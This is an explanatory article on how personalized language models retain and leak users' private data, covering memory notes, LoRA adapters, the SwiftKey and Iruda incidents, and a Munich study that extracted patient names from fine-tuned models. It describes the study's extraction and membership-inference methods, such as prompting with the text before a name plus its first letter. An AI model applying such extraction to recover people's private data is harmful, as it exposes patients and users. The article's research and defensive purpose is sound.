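# Privacy Leakage from Language Models Personalized on Local User Data, and the Case for Removing That Data after Deployment

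## How a language model is adapted to one person's data

A language model is a program that predicts the next word or word fragment (a *token*) in a text. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and it generates text by picking a likely one, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Its predictions depend on its *weights*, which are numbers set during training. The models behind current chat assistants have billions of them. In training, an algorithm goes through a large body of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model predicts that text a little better.

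After this process, a model contains no information about an ordinary user's sister, employer or allergies. Companies and researchers add such information by personalizing the model with the user's own messages, notes, emails or records. Who else can then get at that data, and whether anyone can remove it, depends mostly on where the personalization puts it.

Software can keep written notes about the user and paste them into the *prompt*, the text the model processes before it answers. The model's weights stay the same for everybody. A developer can also train a small set of extra weights, an *adapter*, on one user's data and load it when that user sends a request. A third option is to pool text from many users and train the single model they all share, so each person's data can affect the answers other users get.

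### Notes in the prompt

Nearly all the personalization that people encounter in late 2026 works by putting notes and search results in the prompt. The technology lawyers Loomba and Leong (2026) write in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* that an assistant's underlying model "almost never" changes as users chat with it. Many users assume that it does. Instead, the application sends the model the relevant history, or a summary of it, with each new message.

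OpenAI's ChatGPT has had such notes since April 2024. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, they began as a list of "saved memories", short statements that ChatGPT wrote during a conversation, usually after a strong cue such as a request to remember a trip. A year later, OpenAI added a background process that writes its own summary of the user from past chats. Gangwar (2026) reported in *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you* that a stronger version began rolling out to paying users in the United States in early June 2026. Anthropic's Claude keeps a list of short files sorted by topic, and the company's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes how users can read, edit or delete each one.

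Google and Apple rely more on search. Since January 2026, Google has let some American subscribers connect its assistant, Gemini, to their Gmail and Google Photos. A person's emails and photos together often far exceed what the model can process at once, so the software searches for the relevant pieces and gives the model only those, a technique that Venkatachary (2026), in *Building Personal Intelligence*, calls "context packing". Apple's 2026 iPhone system release, iOS 27, merged the assistant Siri with Spotlight, the phone's search function. Klosowski (2026), in *How to Limit What Apple's New Siri AI Can Access*, notes that the added usefulness comes with deeper access to what is on the phone. MacRumors reports that Siri can use Spotlight's index of Mail, Calendar and Messages.

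For *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) analyzed ChatGPT files donated by 80 regular users. The users had obtained the files under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European law that entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds on them. The files contained 2,050 memory entries, the notes ChatGPT keeps about a user, from 65 of the 80 people. The researchers searched the user's message before each entry for words such as "remember", "store" or "save" and found a request in 84 cases, about 4 percent. ChatGPT wrote the other 96 percent without a detectable request.

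A keyword search misses unusually worded requests, so 96 percent is an upper estimate. The result does not seem specific to that sample, though. In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) ran a similar test on the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan and got more than 95 percent. Their search used trigger phrases in several languages and allowed for some typing errors.

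Dash and colleagues also sorted the entries by content. About 28 percent held personal data as the GDPR defines it, and 7 percent held data from the law's specially protected categories, such as health. About 52 percent held psychological information, such as a user's fear of failure in career decisions. Among participants, 35 percent had entries containing health information, although OpenAI's policy was to leave out sensitive details unless the user asked to include them. These shares are rough because another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, did the labelling. On a sample of 100 entries, it agreed with human annotators on the legal categories only 74 percent of the time on average, while the humans agreed with each other 88 percent of the time. The 7 percent figure needs the most caution, since errors at that rate could account for a good part of it.

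Notes sit in what Loomba and Leong call "identifiable, queryable storage", much like a conventional customer database, so a company can in principle find an entry and delete it. In practice, the same information ends up stored in several places. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a saved memory that came from it, and Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* gives the same warning about Claude.

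*FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) tested how well deletion works. In June and July 2026 the researchers held about 3,800 conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Microsoft's Copilot and the companion app Replika, posing as users with invented details that no model could have picked up elsewhere. On average, the memory that a user could view showed about 20 percent less than the assistants had stored. After the researchers deleted everything they could, all five assistants still gave out some of the details. In a separate trial, Gemini leaked stored details to recipients at a rate of 31.9 percent when it wrote emails on the user's behalf. Because the researchers tested the products from outside, they could not easily tell a slow deletion from a hidden copy. Either way, these are failures of record-keeping that a company could fix by tracking all its copies, but this fix would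 not work for a model's weights, which contain no records to track.

### Shared models and personal adapters

Providers of the same assistants can also use user data to update the shared model's weights. OpenAI may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models if the "Improve the model for everyone" setting is on. By default, it does not train on the content of business accounts.

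In *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, Woodward (2026), a Google vice president, describes asking Gemini for the family van's license plate number, which it read from a picture in Google Photos. Woodward writes that such photos and emails are "referenced to deliver the reply" and do not directly train the model. Google does train on prompts and responses, after steps to filter or obscure personal data. But Venkatachary adds that the training material includes "summaries, excerpts and inferences used to help answer your prompts". That description seems to cover an excerpt from an email that Gemini retrieved for an answer, so retrieved data may be less separate from training than Woodward's example suggests. Apple trains its own foundation models without users' private data or interactions.

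Adapters for individual people are still rare. These companies' documents about their assistants describe notes, search and, in some cases, shared training, but no weights trained on one user's text. This is decent evidence but not proof, since companies publish few details of how their memory systems work. Apple's software does use adapters, but mostly for particular tasks. App developers can train one for the language model on the phone, although Blake Crosley, a developer, quotes Apple's documentation as advising most apps against it because adapters take up so much storage. Each adapter also works with only one version of Apple's model, so developers have to train it again whenever Apple updates the model. Apple's guide for these developers allows the training examples to include prompts from people who use the app, in which case every customer receives weights that reflect some customers'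 text.

Companies rarely train a separate model for each user, largely because of the cost. *Towards On-Device Personalization* (Zhong, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that this cost grows at least in proportion to the number of users. Personal adapters may spread anyway, the paper argues, because models small enough to run on a phone make poor use of long prompts full of notes, so training may work better for them. It proposes that each phone train its own adapter. Because one person's text is too little to train on, the phone first uploads it to a server, where a larger model writes additional, similar examples. The user's data therefore leaves the phone, even though the finished model runs there. The founders of Engram, a start-up, want to put a whole team's knowledge into a model's weights, according to Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*.

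Private text also gets into the weights of phone keyboard models, chatbots built from message logs, and models that hospitals adapt to their own reports.

### Fine-tuning and the loss

*Fine-tuning* is further training of an already trained model, called the *base model*, on a smaller, specific set of text. Adjusting the base model's weights with data from one user or a small group produces a *personalized model*.

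Write θ for all the weights together and x₁, x₂, …, x_T for the tokens of the new text. For each token the model computes a probability p_θ, given the tokens before it. Fine-tuning searches for weights that make the following quantity, the cross-entropy loss, as small as possible:

L(θ) = −(1/T) · Σₜ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The loss is zero if the model gives probability 1 to every token that comes next, and it grows as those probabilities shrink. At each step the algorithm computes the gradient ∇L, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights θ a small distance in the opposite direction: θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where η sets the size of the step.

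Suppose one of the user's messages reads "mum's door code is 4417", and treat the code as a single token. The base model might give it a probability of one in ten thousand, which contributes 9.2 to the sum. If fine-tuning raises the probability to one half, the contribution drops to 0.7. The loss also falls when the model learns that this user never writes capital letters. The formula does not distinguish this habit, which the user wants the model to learn, from the code, which the user probably does not want it to learn.

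### LoRA, and how much room an adapter has

Most of a model's weights sit in large tables of numbers, or matrices, which transform the signals passing through the model. Ordinary fine-tuning changes all of them, so a separate copy for each user would be enormous. *LoRA*, short for low-rank adaptation, avoids this by adding a small correction to each chosen matrix:

W = W₀ + αBA

Here W₀ is the base model's matrix, which stays frozen, and α is a fixed scaling number. If W₀ has d rows and d columns, then B has d rows and r columns, while A has r rows and d columns. Their product BA has the same shape as W₀, so the two can be added. The number r, called the *rank*, is much smaller than d. Training minimizes the same loss as before but adjusts only B and A. When a signal z arrives, the layer computes W₀z + αB(Az). A reduces the signal to r numbers, and B expands it back to d. The adapter consists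 of the B and A for every matrix being corrected. A company can keep one base model and switch adapters from one user to the next.

A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights. With r = 8, B and A have 4,096 × 8 weights each, or 65,536 in total, which is 1/256 as many. An adapter for 64 such matrices has about 4.2 million weights. At two bytes per weight, it takes up about 8 MB, compared with about 2.1 GB for the 64 original matrices.

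Five thousand messages of a hundred characters each amount to about 0.5 MB, so the adapter has about sixteen times as many bytes as the messages that trained it. It is large enough to contain them, but that does not show that it does. Training adjusts the weights to improve predictions rather than copying sentences into them, and most of the adjustments may reflect tone, vocabulary and recurring subjects. Even a far smaller adapter could hold sensitive information, since a door code takes only four bytes. Only experiments can settle how much adapters reveal, and their results so far conflict.

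### What can leak, and the defenses

*Memorization* is a model's retention of specific training text, such as a door code, rather than general patterns, such as a habit of leaving out capitals. *Extraction* means getting a model to output text or personal details from its training data. *Membership inference* means working out whether a given text was in the training data. An attacker who already has the text can check whether the model predicts it unusually well. If the model was trained on an HIV clinic's patient letters, learning that a patient's letter was in the training data reveals their diagnosis.

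Two of the standard defenses act during training. In *federated learning*, participants called *clients*, such as phones or hospitals, train a model jointly. Each client keeps its own text, trains on it, and sends out only an *update*, the resulting changes to the weights. *Differential privacy* adds noise during training so that any one person's data can change the result by at most a set amount. This guarantee has an exact mathematical form, and Google has applied it to its Gboard keyboard.

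*Unlearning* changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on chosen data. The data to remove is the *forget set*, and the data whose effect should stay is the *retain set*. *Exact unlearning* yields a model that matches one retrained without the forget set, whereas *approximate unlearning* aims only to come close to it.

Unlearning is a research problem at all because deleting the source file does nothing to the model. Training needs the file only while it runs. After n steps the weights are

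θₙ = θ₀ − η(g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ)

where each g is the gradient from one batch of text. Once the sum is complete, the model runs on θₙ alone and never opens the file again, so erasing the file leaves every number where it was. Nor can an engineer simply look up the term that came from one message and subtract it. Developers do not usually keep the separate terms, and even a complete log would fall short, because the algorithm computed every later gradient at weights that the message had already moved. Take the message away and all the terms after it would have come out differently.

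Jarin and colleagues quote draft guidance from the UK's data protection authority, the Information Commissioner's Office, which warned that erasure "may not be possible without retraining the model" or deleting it altogether. Personal adapters are an exception because the base model never changes, so deleting every copy of the adapter also removes the data's influence. Some designs use adapters for this reason.

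### Who can reach an adapted model

The privacy risk from training text retained in a model's weights depends on who can access the model. Any user can enter prompts and read the answers. If the model serves one person, this matters mainly when someone else uses that person's phone or account. The users of a shared model are strangers to the people whose text trained it.

In joint training, the other participants receive the shared weights each round and can compare versions. The server operator sees the updates that clients send, unless the system hides them, and under a design like the one from Zhong and colleagues it also receives the raw text. Someone may also obtain the weight file through theft, from an old backup, or because its owner published it. An 8 MB adapter is small enough to email. Anyone with the file and its base model can read the exact probability of every token and try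 as many prompts as they like, with no company filter and no log of the attempts.

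## Two products that showed people strangers' private text: SwiftKey and Iruda

Users of two consumer products have read strangers' private text without model weights or technical skill. In July 2016 SwiftKey, a phone keyboard, offered some users other people's email addresses and phone numbers. In December 2020 and January 2021 Iruda (or Lee Luda), a South Korean chatbot, answered users with sentences that real people had typed in private chats. Both companies had built language models from private messages, but in each case the evidence suggests that the text came from a copy stored outside any model's weights, not from extraction.

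### What SwiftKey kept about each user

SwiftKey suggests the next word while a person types. As Engadget's *SwiftKey for Android is now powered by a neural network* (2016) explains, the app of that summer looked at the last two words, checked them against a large database and offered the three words most likely to follow. Engineers call this an *n-gram* model. In its simplest form it only counts:

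P(w | u, v) = count(u, v, w) / count(u, v)

The probability of a word w after the words u and v is the share of past cases in which w came next. If someone has typed "me at" twenty times and followed it with the same work email address eighteen times, the model gives that address a probability of 0.9 after "me at".

Two words give little context for a guess, so SwiftKey added phrases that each user typed often, and users could link their Gmail and social media accounts to supply more. The result was closer to a list of what the user had typed than to a model with adjusted weights. An email address was on the list because the software had saved it so that the user would not have to type it again. SwiftKey added a neural network to its main app only in September 2016, after the incident. It still kept each user's habitual phrases in the n-gram model, ran the two models side by side and showed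 the three most likely words from either.

The company also stored each user's language model in the cloud, so someone who bought a new phone could log in and get the same suggestions as before.

### Strangers' addresses in the suggestions

In late July 2016, a Reddit user reinstalled SwiftKey on a Samsung phone, logged in, and began getting German suggestions despite never having typed German. The keyboard also suggested a stranger's email address. The user then deleted the SwiftKey account, but the German words and the address stayed on the phone. Another user got Spanish suggestions after a factory reset, according to Naked Security's *SwiftKey pulls the plug on its leaky sync*.

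MacSurfer's *SwiftKey app leaked users' email addresses and phone numbers to strangers* gives the fullest account, from a person in the legal profession who asked to remain anonymous. A stranger had written to say that a phone she had just bought as new was suggesting two of the source's email addresses, one personal and one for work. She then typed each letter of the alphabet and reported the suggestions, which included the names of the source's friends and the addresses of private servers used for work. When she typed a zero, the keyboard suggested the phone number of someone the source had recently called. This is a single anonymous account, but it fits what the others described. It also shows that drawing private text out of a model of this kind can take little more than typing single characters.

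The stranger guessed that the phone had a previous owner who had returned it to the shop. SwiftKey blamed a bug in its synchronization service. Android Authority's *SwiftKey update fixes privacy-threatening account error* reports that phones had synchronized with the wrong accounts and so received suggestions drawn from someone else's typing. By this account, the keyboard was working as designed but with the wrong person's data. The company never published a detailed technical account, so the explanation rests largely on its word, but the symptoms support it. The strange suggestions arrived after a reset or a new installation, which is when a keyboard downloads its backup. They also included an entire foreign language, as one would expect if a phone had received another person's whole model.

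SwiftKey's statement, which TNW (2016) printed in full, called the matter an "inconvenience" that "did not pose a security issue for our customers". It said that email addresses had appeared only "in some rare cases" and that the vast majority of users were unaffected. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Disables SwiftKey's Cloud Sync to Prevent Data Leaks* pointed out that the company gave no figure, and objected that leaking someone's email address is always a security concern. The company may have meant only that nobody had broken into its systems. In any ordinary sense of "security issue", the claim is hard to reconcile with a stranger reading out the addresses of private work servers.

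The company quickly turned off cloud synchronization, which also stopped people from backing up their language models, and removed email addresses from the suggestions. Android Police (2016) reported that a temporary fix then restored synchronization for ordinary words only. SwiftKey deleted every number and email address the app had learned, then resumed suggesting numbers and email addresses in a test version in late August. The main release followed within days.

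SwiftKey could delete them because its models held words and phrases as separate entries. Software can search a list for digits and the "@" sign and delete whatever matches, but it cannot do this with the weights of a neural network. All users lost their own saved numbers and addresses along with any that belonged to strangers. A friend's name contains neither digits nor "@", so this search would have missed some of what the stranger with the new phone read out. Once synchronization worked again, the correct backup may have replaced the entries it missed anyway.

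Microsoft, which had bought SwiftKey a few months before the incident, now keeps the backup in each user's own OneDrive cloud storage. The folder holds the learned words in a file people can read and in a second version that the keyboard uses for its predictions. Deleting the folder leaves the model on the phone. The Reddit user had a similar problem in 2016, and Jarin and colleagues found the same problem of multiple copies in chat assistants' memory.

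### Where Iruda's sentences came from

Scatter Lab, a start-up in Seoul, ran two apps, Text At and Science of Love, that analyzed the emotions in people's conversations on KakaoTalk, a popular South Korean messaging service. On December 23, 2020, it launched Iruda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old college student, on Facebook. More than 750,000 people used the chatbot within three weeks, according to Yonhap's *Developer of AI chatbot service fined for massive personal data breach* (2021). Scatter Lab suspended it in January 2021 amid complaints about its offensive remarks on sexual minorities. On January 12, the country's data protection regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, began investigating how the company had made the chatbot.

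According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The First Case Where the Personal Information Protection Act was Applied*, the commission found that Scatter Lab had used its customers' KakaoTalk messages in two ways. It trained Iruda's model on about 9.4 billion messages from some 600,000 people without first deleting or encrypting the names, phone numbers and addresses in them. It also put about 100 million messages from women in their twenties into a database of replies. Iruda answered users by picking a sentence from this database and sending it, rather than composing its own.

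A program of this kind can be written as

reply = the sentence s in S with the highest score f_θ(c, s)

where c is the conversation so far, S is the store of sentences and f is a model with weights θ that rates how well a sentence fits. The training on 9.4 billion messages affects only θ, and θ decides only which sentence comes out. The words themselves come from S. If Scatter Lab had replaced θ with random numbers, Iruda's replies would have made no sense, but each would still have been something a real woman had typed to someone she knew. If it had emptied S, Iruda would have had nothing to send.

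According to *Case Study of the AI Chatting Service's Violation of the PIPA* (Park, 2021), a Korean lawyer's note on the decision, the commission also found that Scatter Lab violated the law by sharing these conversations without pseudonymizing them, that is, without replacing the details that identify people. If a sentence contained a friend's name or a street, a stranger who received it would therefore have seen that detail. No attack was necessary, because the product worked by sending stored sentences to strangers.

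### The penalty, the discarded model and the lawsuit

On April 28, 2021, the commission ordered Scatter Lab to pay 103.3 million won (then about $92,900), made up of a 55.5 million won surcharge and a 47.8 million won fine. It was the first time South Korea had penalized a company for indiscriminate use of personal data in AI. The penalty came to about 15 US cents for each person whose messages Scatter Lab used for training.

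Much of the decision concerned consent. The apps' terms mentioned "new service development", and Scatter Lab treated logging in as agreement to them. The commission held that nobody could have foreseen Iruda from those words. Park notes that it also held that users had not agreed to a service in which other people might see their conversations. It found eight violations in all. The company had collected data from about 200,000 children under 14 without their parents' consent, and it had processed information about people's sex lives without asking for separate consent. Jo reported in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'* that the company had also failed to destroy the data of people who had left the apps.

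Scatter Lab had already decided in January to discard both the reply database and the conversation model once the official investigations were over. Regulators elsewhere have forced companies to destroy models, but here the company announced it first. Koo, in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded*, reported that Scatter Lab would delete the original messages for users who asked. The usual problem is that a model remains after its training data is deleted, but here the messages of anyone who did not ask could remain after the model was discarded.

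The company said that its database held only separate, de-identified sentences, and that the model had learned conversation patterns from de-identified text. It also said that because the model stored data as vectors, meaning lists of numbers, there was "absolutely no risk of personal information leakage". The commission's findings contradict the claim about de-identified text. The argument about vectors is a bad one, since every neural language model stores what it has learned as numbers, including models that can reproduce their training text. The company's conclusion may still have been nearly right for this model. It only scored sentences and did not write them, so it would probably have allowed membership inference at most, and not extraction.

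Users also sued, with about 300 people joining at the start, according to Kang's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Personal Information Leak Class Action Lawsuit Officially Begins*. On June 12, 2025, the Seoul Eastern District Court ruled for the plaintiffs. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells' summary, *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*, the court found that users had not given clear and meaningful consent. It also rejected the defenses that Scatter Lab had pseudonymized the data well enough and that training the chatbot counted as scientific research, which would have needed no consent.

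The court awarded between 100,000 and 400,000 won per person, or roughly $73 to $290. Scatter Lab had appealed by mid-July, according to *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit* (Lee, 2025), and Hogan Lovells also lists the judgment as under appeal. If all 300 original plaintiffs received the highest award, the total would be about 120 million won, not much more than the regulator's penalty. Paying even the lowest award to all 600,000 users would cost 60 billion won.

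### Why neither case proves a leak from weights

From October 2019 to January 2021, Scatter Lab published trained AI models on GitHub, along with 1,431 KakaoTalk sentences. The commission found 22 first names and 34 names of districts or neighborhoods in those sentences, as well as people's gender and whether they were writing to a friend or a partner. Anyone who downloaded the files could have kept them, regardless of what Scatter Lab later deleted. The commission's count covers only the posted sentences, not text extracted from the models. The earliest models were probably not Iruda's, because the commission says Scatter Lab began using customers' messages for Iruda in February 2020.

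To prove that private text came from adapted weights, an investigator would have to match the output to a message in the training data, check that the base model does not produce the same words, and rule out every stored copy the software could have read. The base model check matters because a common phrase or a published address proves nothing. Stored copies cannot be ruled out for SwiftKey or Iruda, because the software had one in each case and its ordinary operation explains what people saw. The two incidents leave open whether anyone has extracted private text from adapted weights outside an experiment.

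Public incidents are a poor way to answer this question. Users see only the text on their screens, so the woman with the new phone reasonably suspected that it was a returned handset. The company can check its own systems but may not publish what it finds. Someone who prompts a downloaded model at home leaves no log, so a successful extraction might never be reported. Researchers can avoid these problems by choosing the private text themselves, fine-tuning a model on it, and prompting the model with no database attached.

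## Patient names in models fine-tuned on hospital reports

In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Ruiz and colleagues (2026) at the Technical University of Munich and its hospital fine-tuned models on real patient records full of names, for tasks that never required the model to output a name. They then tried to extract the names from the models.

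The researchers' main dataset was 26,306 German discharge summaries from the orthopaedics department, written between 1996 and 2014. A discharge summary is the letter a hospital sends to the doctor who takes over a patient's care. It covers the diagnosis, operation, medication and next steps. The model had to write the next-steps section from the rest of the letter. The researchers masked every personal detail they had found in the training examples of that section, so a perfect answer would contain no name. They also used 2,553 pathology reports on bone and soft-tissue tumors, from which the model had to fill in a form with five fields. A third dataset had about 30,000 synthetic financial documents in seven languages, which the model had to sort into 52 types.

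Fine-tuning can encode a patient's name in the model's weights even when the task doesn't require it. If the loss covers the whole report, the model is trained to predict each name in it. If the loss covers only the answer, the names still affect the gradient because the model computes the answer from text that includes them.

Most of the experiments used Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, which has about a billion weights, with a rank-8 LoRA adapter of 1.5 million weights. The researchers ended training when results on held-out documents stopped improving, and they chose the settings based only on task performance. The letters and adapted weights never left the hospital's systems.

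### Completing a name from the text before it

The test simulates an attacker who has a copy of the letters with the names removed, such as an anonymized research dataset, and can send text to the model. The researchers gave the model the 50 tokens just before a name, let it continue with the words it gave the highest probability, and checked whether the name appeared. A 90 percent match counted, so small misspellings were allowed. In a second version, they also gave the model the first letter of the name, which an attacker would have if the hospital had shortened names to initials.

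Without the hint, the base and fine-tuned models each completed one name correctly. With the hint, the base model made 25 correct completions and the fine-tuned model made 91. Each model produced 15 different names, so fine-tuning made the model complete some names more often but did not increase the number of different names exposed.

Even the figure of 91 is unusual. The researchers fine-tuned the model five times with different random starting points, and the other four runs gave 29, 36, 36 and 36. A typical run therefore exceeded the base model's count by about ten completions.

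They also ran the test on larger models and on models from other companies. The table shows correct completions with the one-letter hint, with the number of different names in brackets.

| Model | Base model | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 16 (9) | 21 (12) |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 25 (15) | 91 (15) |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 15 (12) | 47 (19) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40 (22) | 57 (25) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 38 (24) | 24 (15) |
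| Llama 3.1 8B | 83 (41) | 48 (29) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90 (44) | 70 (36) |

The count rose in all four models with fewer than four billion weights and fell in the three larger ones. The smaller changes in this table could be due to chance, given how much the five runs of the smallest Llama differed. The base model column is more regular. Within each family, larger models completed more names before any training on the hospital letters.

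Fine-tuning can lower the count of correct guesses because the model may write a placeholder where it would otherwise have guessed the name. The target sections contained placeholders instead of names, and the small Llama wrote 4,507 of them after fine-tuning, up from 1,788. The effect is stronger for postal codes. Without the hint, the base model completed 775 correctly and the fine-tuned model only 30.

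### Why the base model is there

The base model's 25 correct names are guesses, not leaks, because the letters had never left the hospital. If a letter introduces the patient as "Herr M", a model trained on German text can complete the name as Müller, the most common surname in Germany, and will sometimes be right. It may also copy a name from earlier in the same passage.

Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, estimated how far guesses of this sort inflate counts of memorized text. A model may complete "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe" only because that name is a common placeholder. For an ending s and the opening p that came before it in the training data, they compute

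P(s | p) / P(s)

where P(s) is the average probability of the ending after many other openings from the same data. A ratio near 1 means that the ending is about as likely after anything else. In the Llama and OPT models they tested, between 55 and 90 percent of the sequences that earlier methods would have labelled memorized were consistent with being merely common. That study examined the huge datasets of a model's original training, so the share among patient names could be quite different.

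Besides exact completions, the Munich researchers counted every output that matched any name in the dataset, including another patient's name. On this any-name count, without the hint, the base model scored 1,940 and the fine-tuned model 1,604. Prompts that pressed the models to reproduce the text raised the fine-tuned model's score to as much as 46,186 and the base model's to 45,637. Because the base model's score rose almost as much, nearly all of the extra matches must be plausible names that happened to belong to someone in the 26,306 letters. They are therefore poor evidence for Szep and colleagues' conclusion that their standard test gives only a lower bound on memorization.

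Even the base model is a weak control, as Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, explain. It has not learned the task, so it also lacks everything that any set of similar letters would teach, such as where this hospital puts the surname. They use a different reference, a second model fine-tuned in the same way on the other half of the records:

advantage = log p_θ(name | context) − log p_ref(name | context)

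Suppose the base model gives a patient's surname a probability of 1 in 1,000. A model fine-tuned on other patients' letters gives it 1 in 50, because it has learned the format, and a model fine-tuned on this patient's letter as well gives it 1 in 40. That final probability is 25 times the base model's, an advantage of 3.2, but only 1.25 times that of the model fine-tuned without this patient's letter, an advantage of 0.2. Only the smaller advantage reflects the patient's own record.

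Szep and colleagues report that fine-tuning made the model much more confident about the names in the letters. Some of that confidence may come from learning the letters' format rather than from memorizing the names, and a comparison with the base model cannot separate the two. The same is true of the ten or so extra completions in a typical run, so the small Llama may have learned even fewer names from particular letters.

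### What makes a name more likely to come out

Names that appeared more often in the discharge summaries were only slightly easier to recover, although research on models' original training had found that repetition increases memorization. For every hundred additional appearances, the model produced a name only about five more times, and frequency explained less than 24 percent of the variation in how often names came out. This analysis used the any-name count from a single run, and lucky guesses in that count would blur any pattern. Names in the letterheads also suggest a weak relation, since they were among the most frequent but the model memorized them only when the researchers raised the learning rate, the size of each training step, about tenfold. The researchers suspect that the surrounding text, and how useful a detail is for the task, matter more than repetition.

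Names in letterheads and signatures mostly belong to doctors. The study counts them together with patients' names, so its totals do not show how many patients the model exposed. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) found 3,192 protected health details in 10,000 responses from a fine-tuned Llama 3 model with eight billion weights. Of these, 901 were names, but the example given for names is a doctor's signature line, so it is also unclear how many belonged to patients.

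Raising the adapter's rank eightfold left the total number of recovered names, counting repeats, unchanged but increased the number of distinct names. This is a small piece of evidence in a wider dispute over how much information adapters can store. More text before the name improved recovery up to about 50 tokens, with little gain after that.

Over three runs on the synthetic financial documents, the researchers recovered English and Spanish details at rates about three to four percentage points higher than German, Italian and Swedish ones. The difference is statistically reliable, but it may partly reflect how well the base model guesses in each language. The documents reuse stock names such as "John Doe", and the base model completed 3,402 names correctly before fine-tuning, against 3,601 after.

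Almost nothing leaked from the pathology reports. Neither the base model nor the fine-tuned one completed any name exactly, and the any-name count for all types of detail fell from 265 to 130 after fine-tuning. Szep and colleagues suggest that a small dataset repeats each name too rarely for the model to memorize it. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues varied only the number of training examples and found the opposite, that the model memorized more of each example when there were fewer of them. Their result is better evidence about the effect of dataset size, because the Munich datasets also differ in task, language and type of document. Having few records is therefore not a good reason for a hospital to expect them to be safer.

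In one test, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues attached a made-up patient identifier to each of a set of published clinical cases and fine-tuned models to give the diagnosis. They then gave the models the identifier alone, so a model could answer correctly only if it had memorized which patient had which diagnosis. On this and two other datasets, memorization kept growing long after the model had stopped improving on held-out text, reaching up to about ten times its level at that point. Higher learning rates also increased memorization, which fits what happened with the Munich letterheads. Stopping early, as the Munich researchers did, removed much of the memorization but not all.

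Early stopping helps least with rare details that can't be predicted from the rest of the text. The researchers decide when to stop by looking at the average loss, which depends mostly on ordinary text. In one mixture, 20 of 2,000 training examples asked for a random four-digit number that a model could only learn by memorizing. The model memorized nearly all 20 while its average loss looked normal. A patient's phone number in a long letter is a similar detail.

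### Earlier findings about the task

Before the Munich study, the standard view was that the task decides how much a model memorizes. In *Exploring Memorization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned T5, an older Google model, for several tasks and used a plagiarism detector to look for training text in its output. Like the Munich study, they used the base model as a control. Fine-tuning raised the share of outputs containing training text from 14.0 to 22.3 percent for news summarization and from 1.6 to 8.3 percent for medical dialogue. The share stayed below 1 percent for classifying film reviews, translation and reading comprehension. Zeng and colleagues argued that a summary or a medical answer draws on most of the input, while a few words are enough to classify a review. They also trained one model to summarize a set of customer reviews and another to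 classify them, and the summarization model again reproduced more training text.

The Munich results do not follow this order. The model that classified financial documents revealed the most names, although classification should be a low-risk task. Szep and colleagues conclude that the pattern may not hold for details the task does not need. Their comparison is weaker than Zeng's, since each task had its own dataset and the base model was already good at guessing the financial names. The two studies also measure different things. In Zeng's medical dialogue test, nearly all the increase came from paraphrases, and word-for-word copying did not rise. A name leaks only if the model reproduces it more or less exactly, so a low score for a task under Zeng's method gives little assurance about names.

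The survey *Privacy in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier attack by Jagannatha and colleagues, which used membership inference on models fine-tuned with clinical text and worked better on larger models. More recent results on size are less clear. In the Munich table, fine-tuning added completions only in the smaller models, and Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found no consistent effect of size once training stopped at the right point.

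### Four remedies

Szep and colleagues compared four ways of reducing the leakage. The table gives averages for Llama 3.2 1B on the discharge summaries. The task score measures how closely the model's follow-up plan resembles the doctor's.

| Version | Correct names, with hint | Any-name count, no hint | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 25 | 1,940 | 0.52 |
| Fine-tuned, no remedy (5 runs) | 45.6 | 1,562 | 0.72 |
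| Differential privacy (3 runs) | 27.3 | 327 | 0.70 |
| Unlearning (5 runs) | 29.0 | 1,631 | 0.70 |
| Preference training (5 runs) | 31.0 | 1,343 | 0.72 |
| Regularization (1 run) | 6,841 | 5,388 | 0.68 |

The study stresses that even the best remedies cut exact completions by only about 40 percent, leaving "substantial room for improvement". But there was little left to remove, since differential privacy lowered the average from 45.6 to 27.3 and a model that had never processed the letters scored 25. One run that gave 91 also raised the 45.6 average a lot. Without that run, the three remedies that worked differ from no remedy by only a few names, and from each other by less than the variation between runs.

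Differential privacy did best on the any-name count, with a reported fall of over 60 percent. That figure appears to come from a single run, in which the number of different names matched with the hint fell from 4,453 to 1,589. The average fall on this measure over the repeated runs was 36 percent. A stricter setting should give more protection, but in its one run it produced 17,405 matches with the hint, compared with 11,754 for the unprotected model in the corresponding run. The models with differential privacy also sometimes repeated themselves during the test, so some of the low counts may reflect worse text.

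The researchers say that training with differential privacy was unstable. It often needed larger batches, higher learning rates and longer training, and the results varied. Once they had settings that worked, three runs gave nearly identical task scores, but the any-name count with the hint still ranged from 5,325 to 10,091. Differential privacy kept about nine tenths of the improvement from fine-tuning on the discharge summaries, but less than half on the far smaller set of pathology reports. When Ustaomeroglu and colleagues tested it on essays and clinical cases, it reduced memorization to the level of an untrained model only by giving up most of the improvement. Their own method, which penalizes a token only when its probability rises above that of the reference model, came close to that level with little loss of improvement. It has no formal guarantee, and they did not test it against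 an attacker who adapts to it.

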